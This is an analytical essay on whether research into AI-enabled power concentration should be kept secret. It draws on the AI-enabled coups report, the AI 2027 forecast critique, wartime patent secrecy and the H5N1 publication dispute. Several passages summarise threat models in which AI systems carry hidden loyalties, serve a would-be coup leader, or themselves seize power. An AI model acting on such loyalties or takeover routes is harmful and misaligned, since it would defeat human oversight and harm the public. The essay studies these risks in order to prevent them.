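# The costs of secrecy in research on AI-enabled power concentration

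## What is withheld, and why

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using advanced AI to gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described one version that involves no coup. In her scenario, a country like the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. These groups rely on AI systems that large technology companies run and that favour politicians friendly to those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever offers the best state benefits, and most accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide foreign policy and where investment goes, and shape what the public hears.

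According to Hadshar, AI is different because it can replace human labour. Anyone who wants to run a huge company or overthrow a government today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. A large enough workforce of AI systems would remove that need. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, Hadshar adds that the result could become entrenched, meaning very hard to remove or reverse. Strikes would lose their force once nobody needed human work, and a government run by AI systems could keep serving a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. She counts a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, who work on reducing the risk.

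People trying to prevent AI-enabled power concentration usually have to explain how it could happen, and anyone who wants it to happen can read the explanation too. Some of them therefore favour caution about what the field studies and publishes. This caution becomes a secrecy norm when there is a shared expectation, written or not, that some research should stay unpublished, appear only in redacted form or go only to trusted people.

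### Information hazards

The worry is usually called an "information hazard", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A forum post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes his definition and explains that it excludes the harm done by lies and mistakes. It also notes that the definition concerns risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the post suggests the weaker label "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the strong one to something as broad as all of biological research.

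A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what route, and under what conditions. Because an information hazard is by definition a risk from spreading true information, a researcher who calls a threat model an information hazard is also claiming that it is at least roughly correct. A route to power that would not work might still inspire somebody to try it, but the harm would then come from false information, and the usual remedy for that is criticism.

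Bostrom divides information hazards into many types, and Convergence Analysis describes the first three. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that fission could power a bomb, for example, may be enough for a competent developer to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already published, because someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and an expert who points out the most promising ones shortens the search.

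Published research on power concentration consists mostly of general arguments, many of them built on the existing literature about coups and failing democracies. It contains little that is comparable to a pathogen's genome, so the hazards are mainly that a paper will give someone a dangerous idea or draw attention to one already known. This limits what editing can do, because an editor can cut a sequence or a blueprint and leave the rest of the paper intact, but a dangerous idea is often in the title.

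### Forms of withholding

Researchers can hold work back in several ways:

- They can decline to study a topic at all.
- They can study it and write nothing down, so that the findings travel only by conversation.
- They can write it up for restricted circulation, which means sharing work with selected readers instead of publishing it.
- They can redact, publishing the work with some passages removed.
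- They can delay, in the hope that defences will be ready by the time the work appears.
- They can publish everything in softened language that attracts less notice or provokes fewer people.

The more thoroughly researchers withhold something, the less outsiders can find out about the withholding. Readers can see from a marked redaction that something is missing and roughly where. The public doesn't know that a private memo exists, but its recipients do and can argue with it. When a researcher chooses to avoid a topic, there is no document, and perhaps nobody else ever learns of the choice.

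The authority behind the decision varies too. Colleagues enforce an informal norm by withdrawing goodwill or workshop invitations from people who ignore it. An organisation can adopt a written policy, make someone responsible for applying it, and discipline employees who break it. The state can classify material by law, decide who may see it, and prosecute people who disclose it. A writer who says that a piece of research "has to stay private" could mean any of these, even though a colleague can talk someone out of an informal norm but not out of a classification order.

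In research on power concentration, the clearest documented case of withholding is informal and takes the form of published advice with no penalty attached. Classification appears in the same literature as part of the danger. In the invented scenario that opens the 80,000 Hours profile, the US government puts all AI development under a classified council, and company executives gradually come to use the council for their own ends, out of public view.

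### What the field has published

In April 2025, Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a long report on one branch of the problem. It identifies the most likely culprits by office: leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It also describes three developments that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful systems. The next section, "Concrete paths to an AI-enabled coup", contains short fictional scenarios. The report then presents some fifteen pages of countermeasures and an appendix of proposed rules for the legitimate use of AI.

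The authors never say that they held anything back as too dangerous to print. They do list what they left out, and a footnote describes three further routes to power that they considered but chose not to analyse. An author who was very worried about drawing attention to neglected routes would be unlikely to print that footnote.

This is decent evidence of openness, but a report from which the authors had silently cut a chapter would look the same. The scenarios are only as detailed as a newspaper summary, and the authors do not explain whether they left out details as a precaution or whether nobody yet knows them. They also cite further work by Davidson as "forthcoming". This is surely an ordinary academic delay, but a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the work is being withheld out of caution.

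The authors wanted the report to be read. The forum post that announced it, also called *AI-enabled coups*, urged people in AI companies and governments to act on the risk and linked to the countermeasures. It even recommended working through detailed coup scenarios, including the weak points of specific institutions, to build better threat models of AI systems seizing power for themselves. Tom Davidson, the lead author, made the case at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, then again in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) and AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought devoted an episode of its own podcast, *How can we prevent AI-enabled coups*, to the remedies. In another Forethought episode, the speakers openly ask whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space.

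Davidson and colleagues give reasons that favour this publicity. They argue that countermeasures must be in place before AI systems can meaningfully assist a coup, so work on them cannot wait. They also hope that a broad consensus, formed before anyone knows who will hold the most power, would let powerful people keep one another in check. Such a consensus can form only if many people know about the risk. Restricting circulation would also be awkward because the readers best able to act on a private memo work in AI companies and governments, whose leaders the report warns about.

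For AI companies, the same authors recommend something closer to a formal disclosure policy. Companies should publish redacted versions of sensitive material and share more of it with trusted actors. If a company does not release a powerful capability to the public, the authors want it to give access to a wide range of others. Possible recipients include the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, legislators from more than one party, foreign officials, journalists and academics. The proposal covers what companies know and can do, and does not address how researchers should treat their own papers. Still, it shows that the authors accept some secrecy and would share the secrets among people with different interests.

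Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours is more guarded than the report she co-wrote. She warns that efforts to prevent power concentration could backfire, because raising public awareness of the risk also raises awareness of it among people who want power. She sees three ways this could happen. Those who stand to gain from concentrated power might organise against the countermeasures. Power-seekers might pick up ideas from published accounts of how small groups could gain power. Or people who believe everyone else is seeking power might scramble to get it first.

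Giving people ideas is a textbook information hazard. The scramble, however, requires no true information about how to seize power. People only have to believe that their rivals are plotting, even if they are not, so redacting technical detail would not stop it. Readers raised this possibility early, in the public comments under *AI-enabled coups*. One imagined leaders responding to the risk by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies, and another replied that this amounts to staging a coup before someone else does. Both were speculating, and nobody in the thread offered a case of it happening.

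To lower the risk of backfire, Hadshar suggests being thoughtful about it and choosing less adversarial words, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". She also prefers work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, so she favours transparency measures and audits for hidden aims in AI systems over detailed threat-modelling. This preference is in tension with the enthusiasm in the announcement for gaming out coups in detail, which suggests that even close colleagues have not agreed on how much detail is safe. Hadshar also applies her advice on wording loosely, since she uses "AI-enabled power grabs" as a heading in the same profile. She outlines several of them there, though she tells readers that the companies in her opening scenario are made up and that she has no real actors in mind.

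For now, 80,000 Hours thinks most people should bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. One reason is fear that the work could backfire. The other, unrelated to secrecy, is that the field is young, with few jobs and few projects that could absorb many people. 80,000 Hours tells well-placed readers, however, that this is quite likely the best thing they could work on. It also says that people who doubt their own judgement on such matters, and have nobody with good judgement to consult, should probably pick another problem. Advice of this kind influences who enters the field, even though the profile forbids no topic.

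How much work researchers in this field withhold is unknown. No public count exists, and the most thorough withholding leaves no public trace. Funding records would not settle the question either. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on the subject, worth $4 million, and noted that more money was available privately, but privately funded research can still be fully public. The published record shows that some people in the field advise caution and that the field's best-documented report was released with a publicity campaign, but it does not show how many drafts remain unpublished.

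### The reason for holding back, and its price

One reason to withhold research on AI-enabled power concentration is that it could prompt a reader to try to seize power. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power-seeker starts out wanting something much more moderate than control of a country, and that leaders might contemplate seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity. A well-argued paper could show such a person that a vague advantage is an opportunity. Nobody can recall a published paper, and a seizure of power that it prompted might also be irreversible, because a group that entrenched itself with AI could hold on for a very long time. Defenders, meanwhile, often don't need the dangerous details. A company can protect its systems against tampering by insiders without a public account of how an insider would exploit them. A researcher who has found a new route to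 power therefore has good reason to hesitate before publishing, although the balance of harm and benefit will differ from one paper to the next.

Withholding research causes four problems. Mistakes are likely to go uncorrected when few people see the work. A few people or organisations decide what gets published, funded or shared, and therefore what everyone else may read. Outsiders who cannot examine the reasons for secrecy begin to suspect the motives for it, and they have more cause than usual when the subject is small groups with unchecked power. Newcomers and critics stay away because they are unsure what they may study or say.

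## How withheld work escapes correction

Suppose a researcher writes a private memo about a safeguard against a head of state who uses AI systems to defy the courts. The argument relies on the false claim that a certain agency could lawfully refuse an order. The researcher sends the memo to five colleagues who also study AI-enabled power concentration.

None of the five reviewers is a lawyer. They check the parts they know about, mostly the reasoning about AI systems, and find them sound. If the researcher had published the memo, a constitutional lawyer might have read it. The researcher could also have sent it to a lawyer privately, but only after realising that the law was the weak part. People who pick their own reviewers tend to choose ones who can check for the weaknesses they already suspect.

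A reader who does see the error also needs a reason to point it out. Strangers can build a reputation by finding a mistake in a well-known paper. A reader on a short confidential list can't tell anyone else about the discovery, and may worry that after a harsh reply they won't be sent the next memo. Privacy can also help, since some colleagues are blunter in a document that nobody else will see. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the author takes criticism.

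Suppose one of the five asks a lawyer friend, learns that the agency would have to obey, and tells the author. The author fixes the memo, but the other four recipients still have the old version. One of them has already assured an AI company that the safeguard is reliable. Because the memo was confidential, the company never saw it and has no way to learn that the author has changed it. Readers of published work also miss corrections, but they at least have a title to search for.

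How work is withheld affects how easily others can correct it. When researchers share findings only in conversation, critics have no fixed text to check and can't be sure which version of a claim is current. A marked redaction leaves the rest of a paper open to criticism, but the missing passage may contain the mistake. Delaying publication postpones outside checking, possibly until after insiders have acted on the result. A researcher who avoids a topic because it seems too dangerous may have misjudged the danger.

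### Counting readers

Suppose that each of n readers has the same chance p of finding a given error, and that they read independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader independently has probability p of catching an error, the chance that at least one of n readers catches it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, for example, five readers find the error 23% of the time and sixty find it 95% of the time. The 5% is made up, since nobody has measured how often a reader of research on power concentration catches a mistake.

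The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people who trained together and read the same forums tend to miss the same things. Suppose, again as an illustration, that there is a 50% chance that all the insiders share a blind spot that hides the error. Their chance of finding it is then half of what the formula gives, or 11% for five insiders and 48% for sixty. Adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50%.

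Adding sixty more insiders raises the chance of finding a mistake from 48% to just under 50%. Adding five outsiders instead, who don't share the insiders' blind spot and each have a 5% chance of finding it, raises the total to 60%. An author who wants to find mistakes should therefore care a good deal about who the extra readers are. Publication helps partly because it reaches people the author would never have thought to invite.

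### Published work that nobody checks

Publishing a paper lets others check it but doesn't ensure that they do. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable AI systems compatible with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to break the result) of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie argues that even the top of that range means the practice cannot be common.

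This was a pilot, and Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so we don't know whether a second coder would have agreed. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and two coders, is under way. Some of the ten papers may also have been replicated after they appeared, which the test would miss because a paper can't cite later replications. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that publication corrects errors by itself.

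The same papers did much better on uncertainty. Nine of the ten substantively discussed uncertainty or remaining risk, which authors can do without anyone else's help. Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar.

None of this measures research on power concentration directly. Many alignment papers report experiments that other researchers could in principle rerun, whereas a threat model for a coup is mostly argument. Checking it requires persuading someone who knows about military command or constitutional law to read a document about AI. Independent checks may be even rarer in this field, though nobody has counted them.

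### An outsider and the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. The group also published a model of when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended a trend in "time horizons". An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human an hour.

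The project's team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. But the team also said that almost none of the people who received late drafts of the story looked at the write-up of the timelines model. The team asked a few forecasters to review that part, but mainly to estimate the numbers that went into it. The number of reviewers is therefore a poor guide to how many people had examined the model's structure.

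In June 2025, a computational physicist who posts as titotal and claims only some familiarity with AI published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Titotal explained that the original plan had been to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. But the forecast kept spreading, so titotal spent spare time going through its roughly 300 lines of code and wrote a critique almost as long as the forecast's write-up. Nobody would have had that motive to check an obscure private forecast with the same faults.

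One objection concerned a curve to which each of the main forecasters gave roughly 40% of the probability. On this curve each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever AI systems can do at the start. A Reddit user had already cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a short period, but the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one.

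Run backwards, the model also implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere in the write-up that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. Members of the team had compared new AI systems with their forecast using a graph that did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed this, checked the curve against actual simulations, and agreed that it was unrepresentative.

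The team had publicly offered to pay for useful criticism, and it gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In December 2025 it published a full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Correcting the mistakes that titotal had directly identified, chiefly a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research tools, moved the median arrival date by about nine months. All the changes that titotal and Johnson had prompted, plus a few of the team's own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

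The team rejected most of titotal's other criticisms. It conceded that it had explained the case for faster-than-exponential growth poorly, but said it should have given such growth even more weight than Lifland's original 45%. It also denied that the model was "bad", arguing that large revisions are normal in a young field. It cited an earlier model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, the lead author of the coups report, where correcting some key estimates seems to have moved the median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Public criticism did not resolve the main dispute, but anyone can now read both sides and run the code.

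The critic made mistakes too. At first titotal accused the write-up of omitting a parameter that was in one of its tables, then added a retraction and an apology to the critique. Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, so private and public checking both played a part.

Two details complicate this success. The graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a time horizon of 30 minutes for one AI system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instead of 15. The team corrected the figure in later versions of the graph, but the website still showed the old one when titotal wrote. Even a public correction can miss the people most likely to rely on the original. A willing outsider may also see only part of a problem. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had also gone through the simulation code. That person found the unusual curve suspicious enough to set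 its probability to roughly zero, but didn't realize quite how strange it was and missed several other faults that titotal described.

The mere possibility of secrecy can also weaken criticism. A reader commenting on the team's response complained that the post did not justify how it extrapolated to long tasks, but added that this might be "because of infohazard reasons in which case, fair enough". Nothing in the response suggests that the team had withheld any such reasons. A critic who excuses a gap in an argument because a good but dangerous justification might exist may never learn whether the gap was a mistake.

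*AI 2027* is close to research on power concentration in subject and in the people involved, but an outsider could test its forecast by running the code with absurd inputs. Most claims about how a small group might seize power can't be tested this way, so publishing them may expose fewer errors, or expose them more slowly.

### Objections to the coups report

Readers also challenged the coups report publicly, in comments on the announcement by Davidson and colleagues. The most substantial objection was about how much priority the subject deserves. According to the announcement, even if a takeover by a few humans were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI systems, preventing coups would still be a strong cause because so few people work on it. A commenter replied that the one-tenth figure might instead count against preventing coups. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the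 future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the human takeover would also end the race to build AI and so prevent an AI takeover, then the expected loss is larger without it whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

Two people disputed this conclusion and disagreed with each other. One accepted that a successful coup would leave a much lower risk of AI takeover, because AI systems that seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order would evidently be under their designers' control. But anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power, which uncontrolled systems could easily keep. Coups would therefore succeed mainly in futures where the AI systems were obedient anyway and an AI takeover was never likely. On this view, the human takeover mostly replaces futures with no takeover at all,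 so the commenter's calculation fails.

The other defender doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower. Competition between countries might continue after the coup, and AI systems with their own aims might keep using the new ruler for as long as it suited them. A country that had allowed a coup had probably also neglected the audits and computer security that protect against both dangers. But this defender conceded that a single centralised AI project would probably make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely, so people who worry about coups should be careful about opposing centralisation.

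Another commenter asked why companies should ever train "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. If a model learned to refuse certain purposes throughout its training, there would be no unrestricted version for an insider to misuse. The reply called this plausible. Companies could keep models that are useful for internal work without being helpful-only, make unrestricted versions for particular safety tests, and delete them afterwards.

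The coups thread produced some good arguments and a few concessions, but nobody in it announced a revision of the report. The objections concerned priorities and remedies more than factual errors, so the authors had no obligation to revise it. Still, somebody who downloads the report without visiting the thread will miss the exchange about centralisation, which bears directly on what a government should do. Criticism of *AI 2027*, by contrast, led to changes in its model and results.

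### Evidence from secret research

Wartime patents are an example of secrecy enforced on a large scale. From 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and spend up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials, and cancelled most of them on 30 November 1945.

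Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to study how secrecy affects invention. His data cover nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979 and the citations between them. He used the records of three government bodies to identify 8,475 applications under secrecy orders, roughly three quarters of the likely total. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the atomic bomb, because they stayed secret after the general cancellation. Most of the other orders ended at the same time, so an application from early in the war could stay secret for years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for months. This variation makes it possible to test whether longer secrecy went with less later work.

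Among companies outside the wartime research programme, patents that had been secret for long periods were less likely to be cited by later patents. Gross's closer analysis suggests that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Citing an earlier draft of Gross's paper, the *Fact of the Week* (2019) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, reported that later patents cited secret patents filed in 1945 about 15% more often than those filed in 1940. This gives a rough sense of scale, but patents from different years may differ in other ways.

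Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy did achieve its purpose, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war. Gross says readers should weigh the costs against this success.

The orders were hard to correct. Four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose secrecy. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. An official of the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe". Applicants had no right of appeal. An agency that had misjudged an invention would seldom hear from anyone with both the knowledge and the standing to object.

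Only part of this carries over to research on power concentration, namely that fewer people built on work they could not see. Building on a result is one of the main ways people discover that it is wrong, so a field that loses follow-on work probably loses some corrections too. However, the study measures later invention, not surviving errors. Its setting also differs, because a researcher who voluntarily withholds a paper does not face prison or deal with a patent office. Secrecy orders suspended patent rights, so some of the lost follow-on work may reflect lost profits as much as lost information.

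The physicist Richard Feynman described a more direct failure in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below*. The Manhattan Project was separating uranium for a bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In Feynman's account, the higher officials at the plant knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons can sustain a chain reaction with far less uranium. The workers did not know what they were making. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, saw them handling uranium in solution and realised that an accident was possible.

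Los Alamos worked out safe limits and sent Feynman to explain them. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff understood how the danger arose. An officer thought for a few minutes and agreed to let Feynman explain it to them. Once the engineers understood the physics, they redesigned the plant.

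Feynman told this story three decades later and may have polished it, so the details are uncertain, but the mechanism is clear enough. The army had kept the relevant physics from the people who stored the uranium, so they could follow a rule but couldn't tell that it was wrong. Something similar could happen if researchers persuaded an AI company to adopt a safeguard but kept the threat model private. Engineers might install the safeguard exactly as described but leave open the route it was meant to close, because nobody had told them about it.

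### Closed review and Zollman's networks

Oak Ridge was also a success for closed expert review. The physicists who found the danger worked inside the same secret programme, and newspaper readers could not have done their calculations. A small group of well-chosen experts can outperform a crowd. In the formula, five readers who each have a 45% chance (also an invented figure) of finding an error will find it about 95% of the time, the same as sixty readers with a 5% chance each. Closed reviewers may also have evidence that outsiders lack, and they can be paid to read the tedious parts.

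A researcher who wants to keep a threat model private can therefore reduce the risk of error considerably by recruiting specialists from outside the usual circle and asking at least one of them to argue against it. This works much better than sending the draft to friends, but less well when the researcher has misjudged which expertise matters. At Oak Ridge, the correction depended on Segrè, who was visiting about a different problem and happened to have the right knowledge. Closed review also does little for people who have already heard the conclusion second-hand, unless someone keeps a record of who they are and tells them about changes.

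The philosopher Kevin Zollman's computer models pose a deeper challenge, because they suggest that scientists can sometimes do better by communicating less. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, shares the result with certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs on the results they have seen. A scientist who gives up on a method stops producing evidence about it.

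In Zollman's simulations, sparse networks of scientists were slower to settle on an answer but more likely to settle on the right one. When all the scientists share results with one another, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade everyone to drop it, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. When each scientist hears from only a few others, the misleading results spread more slowly. Some scientists keep using the better method long enough to show that it works, and the news gradually reaches everyone.

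Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), gives a historical example. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the human stomach. Researchers widely accepted the result and mostly abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. That idea turned out to be correct about thirty years later. The study was public, and if fewer people had read it, somebody might have kept looking.

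This is a fair objection to the idea that more sharing is always better, but the effect is limited. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran models of this kind with different settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sparse communication helped mainly on hard problems, where the methods are almost equally good and scientists have little data. Research on coups may well count as a hard problem, but it also lacks the steady supply of test results on which the simulated scientists rely, because nobody can try out a threat model repeatedly and report how often it worked.

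Zollman's sparse networks helped his scientists because people kept pursuing different ideas, while one scientist's discovery could still eventually reach everyone. Restricting circulation to one like-minded group does nearly the opposite. Members of a private mailing list all read the same memo in the same week, so a persuasive mistake can convince them together, as it did in Zollman's fully connected network, and there are few of them to begin with. Outsiders who might have kept a rival idea alive can't tell the members what they have learned, because they don't know what the members believe.

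Strong opinions make this worse. In the 2010 paper, Zollman found that either limited information or very firm starting beliefs could preserve useful disagreement for a while. With both, the simulated scientists kept disagreeing indefinitely instead of converging on the truth. To get the benefit of disagreement while keeping work private, researchers would need several groups with different starting views that work separately for a time, then read and criticise one another's conclusions.

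## Who decides what is too dangerous to publish

A researcher who writes a threat model is rarely the only person who can stop it from being published. Several other people or bodies can act as gatekeepers, deciding whether work is funded, published or circulated at all, and most of them can stop it without having to forbid anything.

Authors decide first, because they can drop an idea before anyone else hears of it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible US rules for AI, recounts how Leo Szilard and other physicists held back papers around 1940, before any government asked them to, because the papers might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Publishing it might have corrected an error by German scientists, who mismeasured the same property and turned to heavy water, which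 they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

Senior colleagues have no formal power over a draft, but a junior researcher who needs them as references may treat "I'd keep this private" as an order. The advice can depend on whom the researcher asks. According to *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even senior biosecurity professionals may have different thresholds for calling something hazardous.

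A funder can end a project by funding a different one instead, and it doesn't have to tell the applicant why. Public grants for work on power concentration have been rare, so a rejected applicant has few obvious alternatives. An employer can insist on reviewing a paper before release and take months to do it, or move the author to other work. Forum moderators can remove a post or keep it off the front page, where most readers would have found it.

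Governments have the strongest powers to stop publication, but in the United States the Constitution limits them. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A general argument about how coups might happen would probably not meet that test. Officials can still discourage a paper, for example by attaching publication terms to a grant.

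An author can contest a written refusal much more easily than a grant that never arrives or a reviewer who is always too busy.

### Blame for harm, little credit for benefit

Publishing a paper is the right choice if its expected benefit is larger than its expected harm. Suppose a paper would bring 5 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of causing 300 units of harm. The expected harm is 3 units, so publishing is better. But a gatekeeper who counts all of the harm and only a fifth of the benefit would compare 3 with 1 and withhold the paper.

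More generally, let p be the chance of harm, H its size and B the benefit of publishing. Publication is better when pH < B, but a gatekeeper who counts only a fraction a of the benefit will publish only when pH < aB. With the numbers above, an impartial judge would publish at any risk below about 1.67%, but the gatekeeper only below about 0.33%, so the gatekeeper wrongly withholds papers whose risk falls between those two figures.

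A gatekeeper might give more weight to the risks of publishing than to the risks of withholding because mistaken publication is easier to notice. If a published paper inspires a plot, people will ask who approved it, but nobody will find out that a withheld paper would have persuaded a legislature to close a loophole. The wartime patent official who described a tendency to "play it safe" had the same incentive.

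The bias may be weaker in research on power concentration than in fields such as virology, because blame requires someone to trace the harm to the paper. A coup has many causes, and its planners are unlikely to reveal which papers they used. But colleagues can disapprove of a paper as soon as it is published, whether or not it causes harm. Authors also have an incentive to publish, since they get the credit for a successful paper while everyone shares the risk. Nobody has measured how heavily gatekeepers in this field discount the benefits, so the fifth in the example shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

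Strict gatekeeping can also distort the information that gatekeepers receive. *The true cost of fences*, another forum post, gives the hypothetical example of Aaron, who will listen to new research only if it isn't hazardous. Beth thinks her research is hazardous, but she also thinks that talking to Aaron could help prevent a catastrophe, so she has a reason to lower her estimate of the risk or to tell him the plausibly safe parts. Aaron ends up hearing some hazardous material anyway, without being warned that it is hazardous.

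### Millidge and the hazard label

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked at the AI company Conjecture, published an essay against the overuse of secrecy norms in AI safety. He had initially supported these norms. His main argument was that calling an idea an information hazard keeps others from getting the evidence they would need to contest the label. Critics can't show that an idea is wrong or already known if its author won't tell them what it is.

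According to Millidge, people who believe they have had a dangerous idea rarely search the literature properly, because they don't intend to pursue it. They also rarely test it, since testing takes a lot of work and their colleagues may disapprove. So they usually don't find out whether the idea is new or whether it works. He says he often heard of "super infohazardous" ideas that, once he was told them, turned out to have been public for years with mixed results. Someone who never learns this will conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to have, and will apply the label more freely.

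Millidge also thinks the label brings status. The person who applies it claims to have a powerful idea and to be responsible enough to keep it secret, and nobody can show that they are exaggerating. He compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced stock. Inside organisations, access to secret material becomes a sign of rank. Staff are supposed to report possible hazards to their managers, so the people with the most status also decide what is hazardous.

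Leaders can avoid questions by saying that the real reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share. Millidge mostly assumes good faith, but he warns that a cynical leader could use the same excuse to keep employees from comparing notes or to threaten a whistleblower. He doubts that a circle of trusted insiders would solve the problem, because they would be overloaded with requests to judge what is too dangerous, and a small group chosen early in a field's history is unlikely to produce most of its later insights.

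He proposes instead that researchers call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it substantially advances AI capabilities, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no safety applications.

Someone shared the essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. One commenter objected that the title was unfair because Millidge accepts that real information hazards exist, and the poster agreed to change it. The commenter thought that people have to judge each case separately, which is generally very hard, and that whether AI safety researchers keep too much secret is an open question worth discussing.

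The same commenter raised several problems with Millidge's test. The danger depends on both the idea and who is speaking. If an unknown person correctly names the next breakthrough in AI, probably nobody will listen, but a famous researcher who names it in a keynote could redirect the field. Requiring proof at scale would also miss the early parts of a breakthrough, such as rocket fuel, which was a step towards rockets but would not have improved any aeroplane. And if other researchers are likely to publish an idea soon anyway, its discoverer loses little by staying silent and working on something else, even if the idea turns out to be wrong.

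Another reply defended secrecy as a small community's only edge over a much larger one. Far more people work on making AI systems more capable than on making them safe, so a discovery that helps both may help the larger group more. On this view, the gap between the two groups is what matters, and openness could widen it even while speeding up safety research.

Readers also asked for examples of ideas that people had wrongly kept secret. One commenter, who admitted to not being an insider, said that staff at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, and had decided it was hazardous shortly before other researchers published it. If this second-hand story is true, it supports Millidge only in part. The staff had not overrated the idea, since it did work, but keeping it secret would have delayed its spread very little.

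Millidge says he is reporting failures he has personally observed, and he names no cases that a reader could check. He was also writing about technical AI research, where someone can run an experiment on a suspect idea. Nobody can test a threat model that way, so a mistaken hazard label on one may last even longer. The argument about a small community's edge applies less well to AI-enabled power concentration, because preventing it depends partly on legislators, employees and voters, who can't act on what only a few researchers know.

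### The bird flu papers

The best-documented dispute over whether research was too dangerous to publish comes from virology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both groups had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans.

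The board unanimously advised against publishing the details. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members wrote that the details could help someone develop a similar virus, so the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication. They recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the methods, and that people with a legitimate need get the rest through a secure system.

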